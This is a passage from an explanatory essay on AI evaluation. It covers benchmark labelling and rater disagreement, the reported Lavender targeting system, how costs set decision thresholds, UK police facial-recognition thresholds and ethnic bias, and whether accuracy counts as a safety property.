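Convenience also shaped the choice of questions. Builders used only easily available datasets for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly relied on them for another 27.0%. Questions written for people can be a poor test of a model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition whose questions use easy numbers because calculators are banned. A model's score on such questions doesn't show how it would handle awkward numbers.

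The 16.0% figure matters whenever two models have similar scores. On a 500-question test, one of two equally good models can easily score two points higher by chance. Without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether a lead of that size reflects a real difference between the models.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse than those it covered. Two experts separately read each of 46 papers, using a written list of questions. Their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the experts often differed about what a benchmark paper had done.

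### Whose answers count as correct?

Benchmark builders rely on people, or increasingly on other AI models, to label whether a picture or a chatbot's reply is harmful, because no laboratory test can show this. Often they ask a few people about each item and keep the majority's answer.

Majority voting can remove a minority's view almost completely. Suppose one person in four would call a certain post hateful. If a benchmark builder picks three people at random to label it, there is only about a 16% chance that two or more will call it hateful. The other 84% of the time, the benchmark will record the post as acceptable, and a model that flags it will lose a mark. The final score doesn't show that a quarter of the public would have agreed with the model.

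*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post. Its results suggest that models trained on the majority label become overconfident about the posts on which people disagree. The evidence covers only one dataset, one family of models and the distinction between "hateful" and "offensive". Three labels per post are also too few to distinguish a real difference in values from one person's misreading.

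Studies with more raters can separate the two better. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The participants rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, on a five-point scale. Between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each image.

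The researchers calculated how likely a member of one group was to give a higher score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. When raters judged how harmful an image was to them personally, the figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.55 for women compared with men. Between the youngest and oldest raters it was 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful others would find the image.

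These differences are modest, and the groups overlap heavily, but they can still change a verdict. Real evaluations often use only three to five raters per image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that a panel of the other raters would probably have passed as safe, about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. An image model could produce all of those images and still be rated safe if the panel came from the other raters.

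Professional training didn't close the gap. Raters whom an earlier project had trained in safety policy called 24% of the images unsafe. They and two automated classifiers all missed many of the bias problems that the diverse panel saw. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the policy or those backgrounds explain the difference. They also chose images because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so ordinary images would probably divide people less.

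An average score hides disagreement among raters. If five people rate an image 1 and five rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had found it moderately harmful. A developer who knew about the split might respond differently, for example by finding out who the five objectors are and what they saw.

Raters who disagree about how strict to be can still help to show which kinds of harm are worse. They are less help when a developer needs to know whether a model has passed, since a stricter panel would fail a model that a more lenient one approves. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, reports that its four raters disputed whether 143 of 525 chatbot responses (27.2%) were harmful. When they rated the prompts, each gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability, but they put the categories in almost the same order of harmfulness.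 *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) describes something similar with automated judges, which agreed only moderately on individual answers but showed broadly the same trends over many.

Someone still has to choose whose labels to use when AI models replace human annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of language models it compared disagreed on the labels for 10–20% of items from a safety dataset. If two sets of labels differ on 15% of yes-or-no items, a model that scores 100% against one set will score 85% against the other, without any change in its behaviour. A company could therefore raise its score more by switching to a different labelling model than by working on its own model's safety.

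Evaluators can decide openly whose standards apply. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a multilingual safety benchmark for which 12 people rated responses for India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. The raters judged whether a response would encourage or enable serious harm, danger or illegal acts in their own country's legal and social context. They rated cultural appropriateness separately, so a rude answer did not have to count as dangerous.

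This makes the labels easier to interpret, but it also builds the faults of local law into them. Taken literally, the rule would classify helping someone practise a banned religion as unsafe. Bean and colleagues recommend describing the raters and choosing metrics that preserve real differences of opinion. Readers could then at least see whose view a score reflects, which they can't do for the 17 question-answering benchmarks whose papers gave no information about their annotators.

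### A correct answer to a wrongful question

All of these problems arise together when the task is choosing people to attack. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published that April by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination.

Abraham reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised its sweeping use. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

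The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definition. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

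*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. The 90% figure is therefore a reported claim, and even if it is right, it means less than it seems to.

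The staff reportedly sampled only people whom Lavender had already selected. They could estimate what share of those people fitted the label, but not how Lavender handled everyone else, so they did not measure accuracy in the usual sense. Democracy Now!, introducing an interview with Abraham, put the number of people on the list at up to 37,000. If the 90% figure held for a list of that size, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, even by the checkers' own definition.

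That definition is the larger problem. The reported test was affiliation with Hamas, while the military said in its reply that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person could be affiliated with it without meeting either condition. Suppose the software selected the 400 people in the sample and 360 of them had some affiliation, which gives 90%. If 280 of the 360 were in the military wing or took part in the fighting, the same selections would score 70% under the legal definition. If only 200 were, they would score 50%.

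The real number under the legal definition is unknown. Abraham reported that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, but did not say how the checkers counted them. The checkers worked for the organisation that ran the system. If they relied on the same intelligence records as Lavender, they would have counted identifications based on mistakes in those records as correct, just as biased arrest data can make a crime model look accurate.

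A better definition would still leave most of the decision open. The military itself says commanders must weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The estimate of civilian harm can also rely on a poor proxy. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised a different Israeli tool that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. After Israel cut off Gaza's electricity, many people couldn't charge their phones, so commanders could have concluded that an area was nearly empty when it was full of people.

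Abraham also reported that another system tracked people on the list so that the military could strike when they were at home at night with their families. The military denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the report is true, the main objection, to bombing men beside their children, would stand even if Lavender had been right about every man it marked.

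## Who chooses the decision threshold, and who bears the errors?

Even when everyone accepts the task and the labels, somebody has to choose the decision threshold. The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a short formula calculates it from that comparison.

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a person has TB. If the clinic flags someone who is well, the harm is C_FP, which consists of a needless laboratory test, lost working hours and some worry. If it misses someone who is ill, the harm is C_FN, which includes delayed treatment and any infections the person passes on in the meantime. Correct decisions count as adding no harm.

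A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than leaving the person alone when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag anyone with at least a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or about 2%. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

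Anyone who sets a threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if they have never thought about one. A clinic that flags people whose predicted risk is 10% or higher is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A 50% threshold treats the two errors as equally bad.

The formula needs real probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of being ill should turn out to be ill. TB software and face-matching software give scores that don't work this way, so users must first check on their own cases how often each score corresponds to actual illness or a true match. The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so a threshold can keep the total low while one group gets most of the false alarms.

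In the earlier example of 10,000 adults, 100 of whom have TB, the health service must now choose between two settings. In the last two columns, one unit of harm is the harm from one false alarm.

| Setting | Ill people found | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm if a miss counts 50 | Harm if a miss counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 990 | 90.05% | 1,240 | 1,015 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 99 | 98.61% | 2,099 | 299 |

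B's accuracy is over eight percentage points higher than A's, but B causes about 70% more harm than A if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 5 times as bad, B causes less than a third as much harm as A.

Setting A finds 35 more ill people than setting B but wrongly flags 891 more well ones, so the two are equally good if a miss is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm (891 / 35). People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which setting to use. A doctor who has seen TB spread through a household may put the ratio well above 25, while a laboratory manager with 300 tests to last the month may put it below. Accuracy can't settle their disagreement because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which neither of them believes.

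### Testing the police's face-matching software

British police have argued over the face-match threshold in software they use to search the Police National Database. They use the database to identify people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software compares each image with about 19 million photographs of people in custody, scores each comparison for similarity, and lists candidates who score above the threshold. An error is called a miss if the software fails to list someone who is in the database, and a false match if it lists the wrong person, whom officers may then investigate.

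The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody images. With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also lists candidates when the right person isn't in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong. The researchers therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people they had left out of the database.

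The table applies their error rates to an imaginary 10,000 searches, half of them for people in the database. The last column compares each threshold with the stricter one in the row above.

| Threshold | People missed | Searches with only false matches | Extra false matches per extra person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 405 | 0 | – |
| 0.85 | 130 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 135 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 655 | 21 |
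| 0.70 | 10 | 1,630 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 is worthwhile if missing someone is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false match. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 65 times as bad. Some people might accept even that ratio, since a false match begins as an entry on a list for an officer to check, but others would ask how often it goes no further than that check.

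False match rates also differed widely by ethnicity and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, but this ratio of about 100 to 1 is imprecise because 0.1% amounts to roughly one search in this test. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects someone in the custody database, not the unknown person in the image, and that the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex.

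The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as national arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of those wrongly placed there, although they accounted for about 69% of the arrests in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and Black women 9%, compared with 1%.

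At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in false matches were too small to be statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. Those misses mainly hurt victims of crime and anyone the offender harms next.

### Raised, then lowered again

The Home Office had the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). Police chiefs learned of them in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then ordered a higher threshold, according to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained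 that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

The NPCC wrote that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether this meant the technology was useful only to people who accepted its biases.

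When the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, police lost possible matches in 420 of every 1,000 searches, but the reported figures don't show how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold missed only about 8% of true matches, which suggests that many of the lost matches may have been false. But the test photographs were generally good, while police often have poor ones. A blurred image can lower the score of a true match, so forces may have lost many real suspects. The NPCC could have found out by following up a sample of the lost matches.

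Police forces were able to influence the decision. According to Jones, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not hear of it until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone consulted the people whose photographs were being searched.

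The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% at the operational setting. The laboratory found a rate of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. This suggests that the police use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups were large.

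### What happened to the safeguards

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything. A trained operator looks at every possible match, an investigating officer checks it again, and both must look for other evidence before acting. If these checks worked perfectly, a false match would only waste a few minutes of police time, but the laboratory did not test them.

According to the NPCC documents, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. On 8 January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary committed 100 miles from where he had been. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that he looked different from the man on camera and offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Officers still took him into custody. His photograph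 was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

The force later told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying that officers had compared the images themselves, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. If they did, the human check also failed. Choudhury is seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, published by his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street Chambers.

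One arrest can't show how often the checks fail, but the police inspectorate looked at them more widely in a November 2026 report. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces. Inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

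The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article. That is well above even the 56% recorded before the NPCC raised the threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same systems.

A better algorithm could ease the conflict by reducing false matches without missing more people. The police were using software from 2020, although its maker had since released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to test the new software in operation in early 2026.

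The government also intends to legislate. On 4 November, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promised an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Two weeks later, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. The bill had not yet reached Parliament.

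### Why the default setting often wins

Many deployers never have an argument like the NPCC's, because the software comes with a preset threshold. To choose a different one, a buyer needs cases with known answers from its own clinic or police force, someone who can analyse them, and a good explanation if the change leads to a mistake. A buyer who keeps the default needs none of these. The tuberculosis project in Manila did this work, but a small clinic may have neither the data nor the staff.

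A vendor has to choose a threshold without knowing how serious errors will be for each buyer. Many machine-learning tools label a case positive when its estimated probability reaches 50%, unless a programmer changes the setting. By the formula above, a 50% threshold implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which few doctors would accept for an infectious disease.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, shows how a default threshold can carry over into use. The police applied a threshold of 0.6, which ID Tech Wire identifies as the default setting of the NeoFace software. This choice may have been reasonable, since the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant imbalance between groups at 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches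 increased and a significant imbalance appeared at the slightly lower settings of 0.58 and 0.56. The police later moved to 0.64, where the laboratory had found no false matches.

A default threshold is a sensible starting point if the vendor tested it in similar conditions. It can also hide the decision about which harms to risk. A police force that leaves the default in place may believe it has made no choice, while the vendor assumes the force will adjust the threshold.

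### Should the deployer decide?

The best argument for letting deployers choose is that their circumstances differ. If 1,500 of the 10,000 adults had TB, as might happen in a clinic for people with symptoms, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, setting A would find 525 more ill people than B and raise only 765 more false alarms. A would be better whenever a miss was more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of about 25 times. A national threshold that suited community screening could be quite wrong for that clinic.

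The harm from a wrong match also varies within a single police force. Officers also use face matching to identify people who are missing or dead. A wrong match in such a case may waste an hour of an officer's time, but in a burglary case it may put the wrong person in a cell for a night. The National Physical Laboratory adds that forces may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Someone far from the investigation would struggle to judge the likely harm or the image quality.

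A deployer may count only the harm that it bears itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a suspect causes 10 units of harm and the police force counts all of it. A false match also causes 10 units: 1 to the force in wasted work and 9 to the person it wrongly investigates. If the force counts only its own 1 unit for a false match, the formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 10), so it should pursue anyone with at least about a 9% chance of being the right person. If it counts all 10 units, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%. The force would therefore pursue many people it ought to leave alone, even if it understood the mathematics and wished no one harm.

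The people who bear the errors are also less likely to complain. Police forces noticed within weeks that they had fewer leads, and they knew whom to complain to. Someone wrongly investigated may never learn that software suggested their name. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, made this point after the inspection, noting that police don't always record their searches. If complaints come only when the threshold is too high, whoever sets it will tend to lower it.

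Damages claims like Choudhury's can shift some of the cost back to the police, but only when the person finds out what happened and can afford to sue. Agreeing on the threshold earlier would also help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tests of dangerous abilities in frontier models have their thresholds set during test design, before anyone has seen the results. The NPCC could similarly have decided in advance how many correct leads it would give up to reduce false matches, and asked people outside the police whether they agreed.

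A regulator or national body could also set a limit and let deployers choose a threshold within it. Live facial recognition already works somewhat like this. Essex Police (2026) cite a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64 and require "a full rationale" for lowering it, while Essex Police chose 55 on their own software's scale.

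That limit is very loose. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST, Parliament's research office, so the limit would have allowed nearly 4,600 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in 2024–25. Because the limit is an average over everyone who walks past the cameras, a force could meet it even if nearly all its false alerts were for Black women.

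## Is accuracy the kind of thing that can be a safety property?

The national limit on live facial recognition requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. Whether this limit on errors is also a safety requirement depends on what "safety" means. Computer scientists who prove facts about programs call a rule a safety property if it requires that something never happen, even something harmless. Safety engineers use "safety" to mean freedom from intolerable risk, and they hold that only a whole system, including its users and surroundings, can be safe. Some accuracy requirements are safety properties in the computer scientists' sense, but meeting one does not make a system safe in the engineers' sense.

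### What computer scientists mean

The term "safety property" comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which deals with programs that run side by side. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs instead. He divided what a programmer must prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his main example, one program puts messages into a store of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first program never adds to a full store and the second never takes from an empty one.

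Another of Lamport's examples, partial correctness, is very close to accuracy. A program is partially correct if, given correct input, it never stops with a wrong output. "The model never gives a wrong answer" is therefore a textbook safety property. But a program that runs forever without answering is also partially correct, so programmers must prove separately that their programs will eventually stop. TB software could likewise satisfy the property by never returning a reading.

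Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made these ideas exact. They represent one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. (They treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever.) If σᵢ is the first i states of the run, then P is a safety property when

for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β.

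A run that breaks the rule therefore breaks it at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. P is a liveness property when

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

"Every flagged person eventually gets a laboratory test" is a liveness property because, however badly a run has gone so far, the test could still come. Adding a deadline, as in "every flagged person gets a test within 14 days", makes it a safety property, because a later test can't undo the missed deadline.

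Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the requirement that software read every X-ray correctly combines "it never gives a wrong reading" with "it eventually reads each X-ray".

The forbidden event only has to happen at a definite point, and it need not be harmful. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is the rule of first come, first served, which a program breaks by serving someone out of turn.

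### Putting accuracy to the test

Neither paper discusses accuracy, but their definitions apply if a run is treated as a sequence of decisions, each right or wrong. For example, a rule might allow a model at most 2 errors in any 100 consecutive decisions. Once the model makes a third error within 100 consecutive decisions, it has broken the rule, and no later decisions can change that. The same is true of any limit of k errors in n consecutive decisions, so all such limits are safety properties.

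By contrast, a requirement of at least 95% long-run accuracy is formally a liveness property. Long-run accuracy is the level that the running average approaches as decisions continue without end. Suppose a model gets its first 1,000 decisions wrong and the next 19,000 right. Its accuracy is then 19,000 / 20,000, or 95%, and if it makes no more errors, the average will keep rising towards 100%. Enough correct decisions can outweigh any bad start, so no finite record can break the requirement.

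Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, reach the same result for a computer's average response time. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that watches a run one observation at a time and keeps a list of the values the final result could still take. For a long-run average, no value ever leaves the list, so the monitor can never rule out that the average will be good enough or that it will be too poor.

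Statisticians can draw conclusions where the ghost monitor can't, because they assume that future cases will resemble past ones. A model whose true accuracy is 95% should make about 50 errors in 1,000 independent cases. If it makes 100, that is very strong evidence that its accuracy is lower. But the strength of this evidence depends on that assumption, which may fail when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see different patients.

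Rewording an accuracy requirement can move it from one class to the other:

| Requirement | Class | What would break it for good |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, ever | Safety | The first error |
| At most 2 errors in any 100 consecutive decisions | Safety | A third error within 100 decisions |
| At least 95% right over the first 10,000 decisions | Safety | The 501st error |
| Long-run accuracy of at least 95% | Liveness | Nothing |

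Likewise, the hundredth false alert breaks the police limit if the limit applies to each batch of 100,000 faces, but no number of false alerts can break it if it applies to the average over all future scanning. A hospital or police force that wants to know promptly when its software has gone wrong should therefore limit the errors in each batch.

Someone must also be able to detect the errors. The formal definition assumes that the run records whether each decision was right. A clinic can count its false alarms, because a laboratory test follows each flag, but it may never learn that a person it sent home had TB. A limit on misses would still be a safety property, but the clinic might be unable to tell when the software had exceeded it.

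### Averages across many places

A published accuracy figure usually describes an average over many people and places. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) again uses response times to explain why a requirement on such an average is of a different kind. An engineer can check each run separately to see whether its mean response time is under one second. The engineer can't check the mean across all runs this way, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They place a limit on the overall mean on the liveness side of their scheme, since further runs with quick responses could always bring the mean back down.

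Suppose 100 clinics each use the same TB software for 1,000 decisions. It is 96% accurate at 99 of them and 50% accurate at the last, where the X-ray machine is unusual. The average is 95.54%, so the software meets a 95% requirement even though it is wrong half the time at one clinic. A limit of 60 errors per 1,000 decisions at each clinic would expose the problem at the 61st error. Clarkson and Schneider make the equivalent point about response times, where a cap on the longest delay in each run gives a safety property. The drawback of a separate limit for each clinic is that the software will occasionally exceed it by chance at a clinic where it normally works well.

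These distinctions help people write enforceable accuracy requirements, but they can't establish whether 60 errors would hurt anyone or whether the limit should be 6.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), safety engineering grew mostly after the Second World War, out of separate efforts to deal with the dangers of nuclear power, air travel, chemical plants and missiles. Safety engineers try to prevent losses, which include deaths, injuries, damaged property, failed missions and environmental harm.

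Much early work in safety engineering concerned parts that broke, which made it easy to equate safety with reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification says. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the standard case against equating the two. She accepts that reliability used to be a good proxy for safety, because most accidents began with a component failure. But in complex systems that depend on software, accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

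The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is probably an example. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, when the software was to shut down the engines. Such sensors often give a brief false signal when a mechanical part moves, as the legs did when they unfolded during the descent. Nobody had written a requirement for the software to discard these signals, so it seems to have treated one as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The sensors behaved normally, the software met its requirements and the engines stopped on command.

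A test of the whole lander could have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly for that test, and engineers did not repeat it with the right wiring. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found compelling evidence of a premature shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, so the board could not rule out other causes.

If this is what happened, the software could have scored perfectly on a test against its written requirements. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the individual parts would not have revealed the danger either, because no part had to fail.

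A machine-learning model can make a harmful error without breaching its specification. For example, a TB model can meet a specification of 90% sensitivity and still miss one in ten people with TB, who may then infect others.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is the measure on which the TB software scored 0.85 among HIV-negative people.) They classify benchmark results, including those for bias, alignment or safety, as properties of a component. They argue that good results are "necessary for responsible design" but don't establish that a system is safe. Their examples include the hospital risk model that predicted costs well and so underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

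They also discuss Boeing's 737 MAX. The company told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to use it in the new airliner. But the airliner's version worked differently in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. A developer who cites a model's benchmark score as evidence that it will be safe in a hospital makes the same kind of inference, from success in one setting to success in another.

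The Chernobyl disaster, Kroll and colleagues' main example of safe components in an unsafe system, is less convincing. They report that investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. But they also say that engineers ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended, and that changes to parts of its control rods were badly recorded. Critics could reasonably say that those parts were not safe to begin with.

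One clear case refutes the claim that reliable parts guarantee a safe system, so the argument does establish that accuracy is insufficient for safety. It doesn't show how often accidents happen this way, or how many accidents more accurate models would prevent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle, after its software failed to recognise her. Kroll and colleagues use the case to criticise the practice of blaming a human backup driver, but better recognition might also have saved her life.

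### Unreliable parts in a safe system

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology uses Leveson's work to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*. He objects that the report defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. That definition directs attention to the model and away from the people, rules and equipment around it. Drawing on Leveson, he argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

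To show that accuracy is not sufficient for safety, he gives the example of face recognition used by someone who wants to persecute a group. This is a stronger case than the Mars lander because the persecutor can do more harm as the software identifies the group's members more accurately. But it applies only where the purpose is harmful, so it gives a hospital no reason to distrust accurate TB software.

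Dobbe uses weather forecasts in aviation to show that high reliability is unnecessary for safety. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements along the way and train for sudden changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast misses 100 of every 1,000 storms and an aircraft's radar misses 10 of every 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, the radar will catch 99 of the 100 storms that the forecast missed, and only one storm in 1,000 will come without warning.

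Halving the forecast's misses would halve the number of surprise storms, so forecast accuracy still affects the risk. The calculation also assumes that the radar's misses are unrelated to the forecast's. If the radar's 10 misses are all storms that the forecast missed too, 10 storms in 1,000 will come without warning instead of one. Dobbe's example shows that a component need not be highly accurate when something else catches its errors, but that other safeguard has to be reliable in the cases where the component is wrong.

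Accuracy can become irrelevant to a danger when engineers remove that danger. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* recommends doing this before adding backups, for example by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one or fitting interlocks. A factory robot might have a camera meant to detect people. If an interlock always cuts the power when the gate to the robot's enclosure opens, a worker who enters through the gate is safe from the moving arm whether or not the camera detects anyone. That protection depends on the interlock's reliability.

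People can make up for weak components as well. Kroll and colleagues cite research on "high-reliability organisations", which sustain strong safety records with equipment that they know to be imperfect. Staff in these organisations investigate small irregularities, check one another's work and take maintenance seriously. This fits awkwardly with the statement that high performance is necessary. The two can be reconciled if "necessary" means good enough for the job that the system gives the component, which may be 99.99% in one place and 80% in another. (Engineers who want to calculate that figure have to start from the hazards of the particular system.)

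### Is safety ever a property of a model?

These arguments concern parts of a larger system, but many companies and governments test frontier models before anyone has decided where to use them. This practice assumes that safety is a property of the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to that assumption in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), writing that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if a context is specified first.

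Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to open a document. A marketing department or a colleague could send almost the same text. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that had to refuse every phishing email would therefore have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

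They make similar arguments about disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. They also argue that the dangerous information was already on the internet and the laboratory work was the hard part. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and each new generation needs a fresh assessment. The argument about missing context depends less on when it was made, but it assumes that the model does only a small part of the work. An AI agent that wrote the email and built the fake login page would have access to the malicious part, unless the criminal split the job between several accounts.

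Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, including misuse that looks harmless, such as cheating on homework. They think the argument also applies to bias, accidents and other failures, though less strongly. They say studying the model makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions within misuse. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children because these are wrong however they are used, and memorised copyrighted text is another exception.

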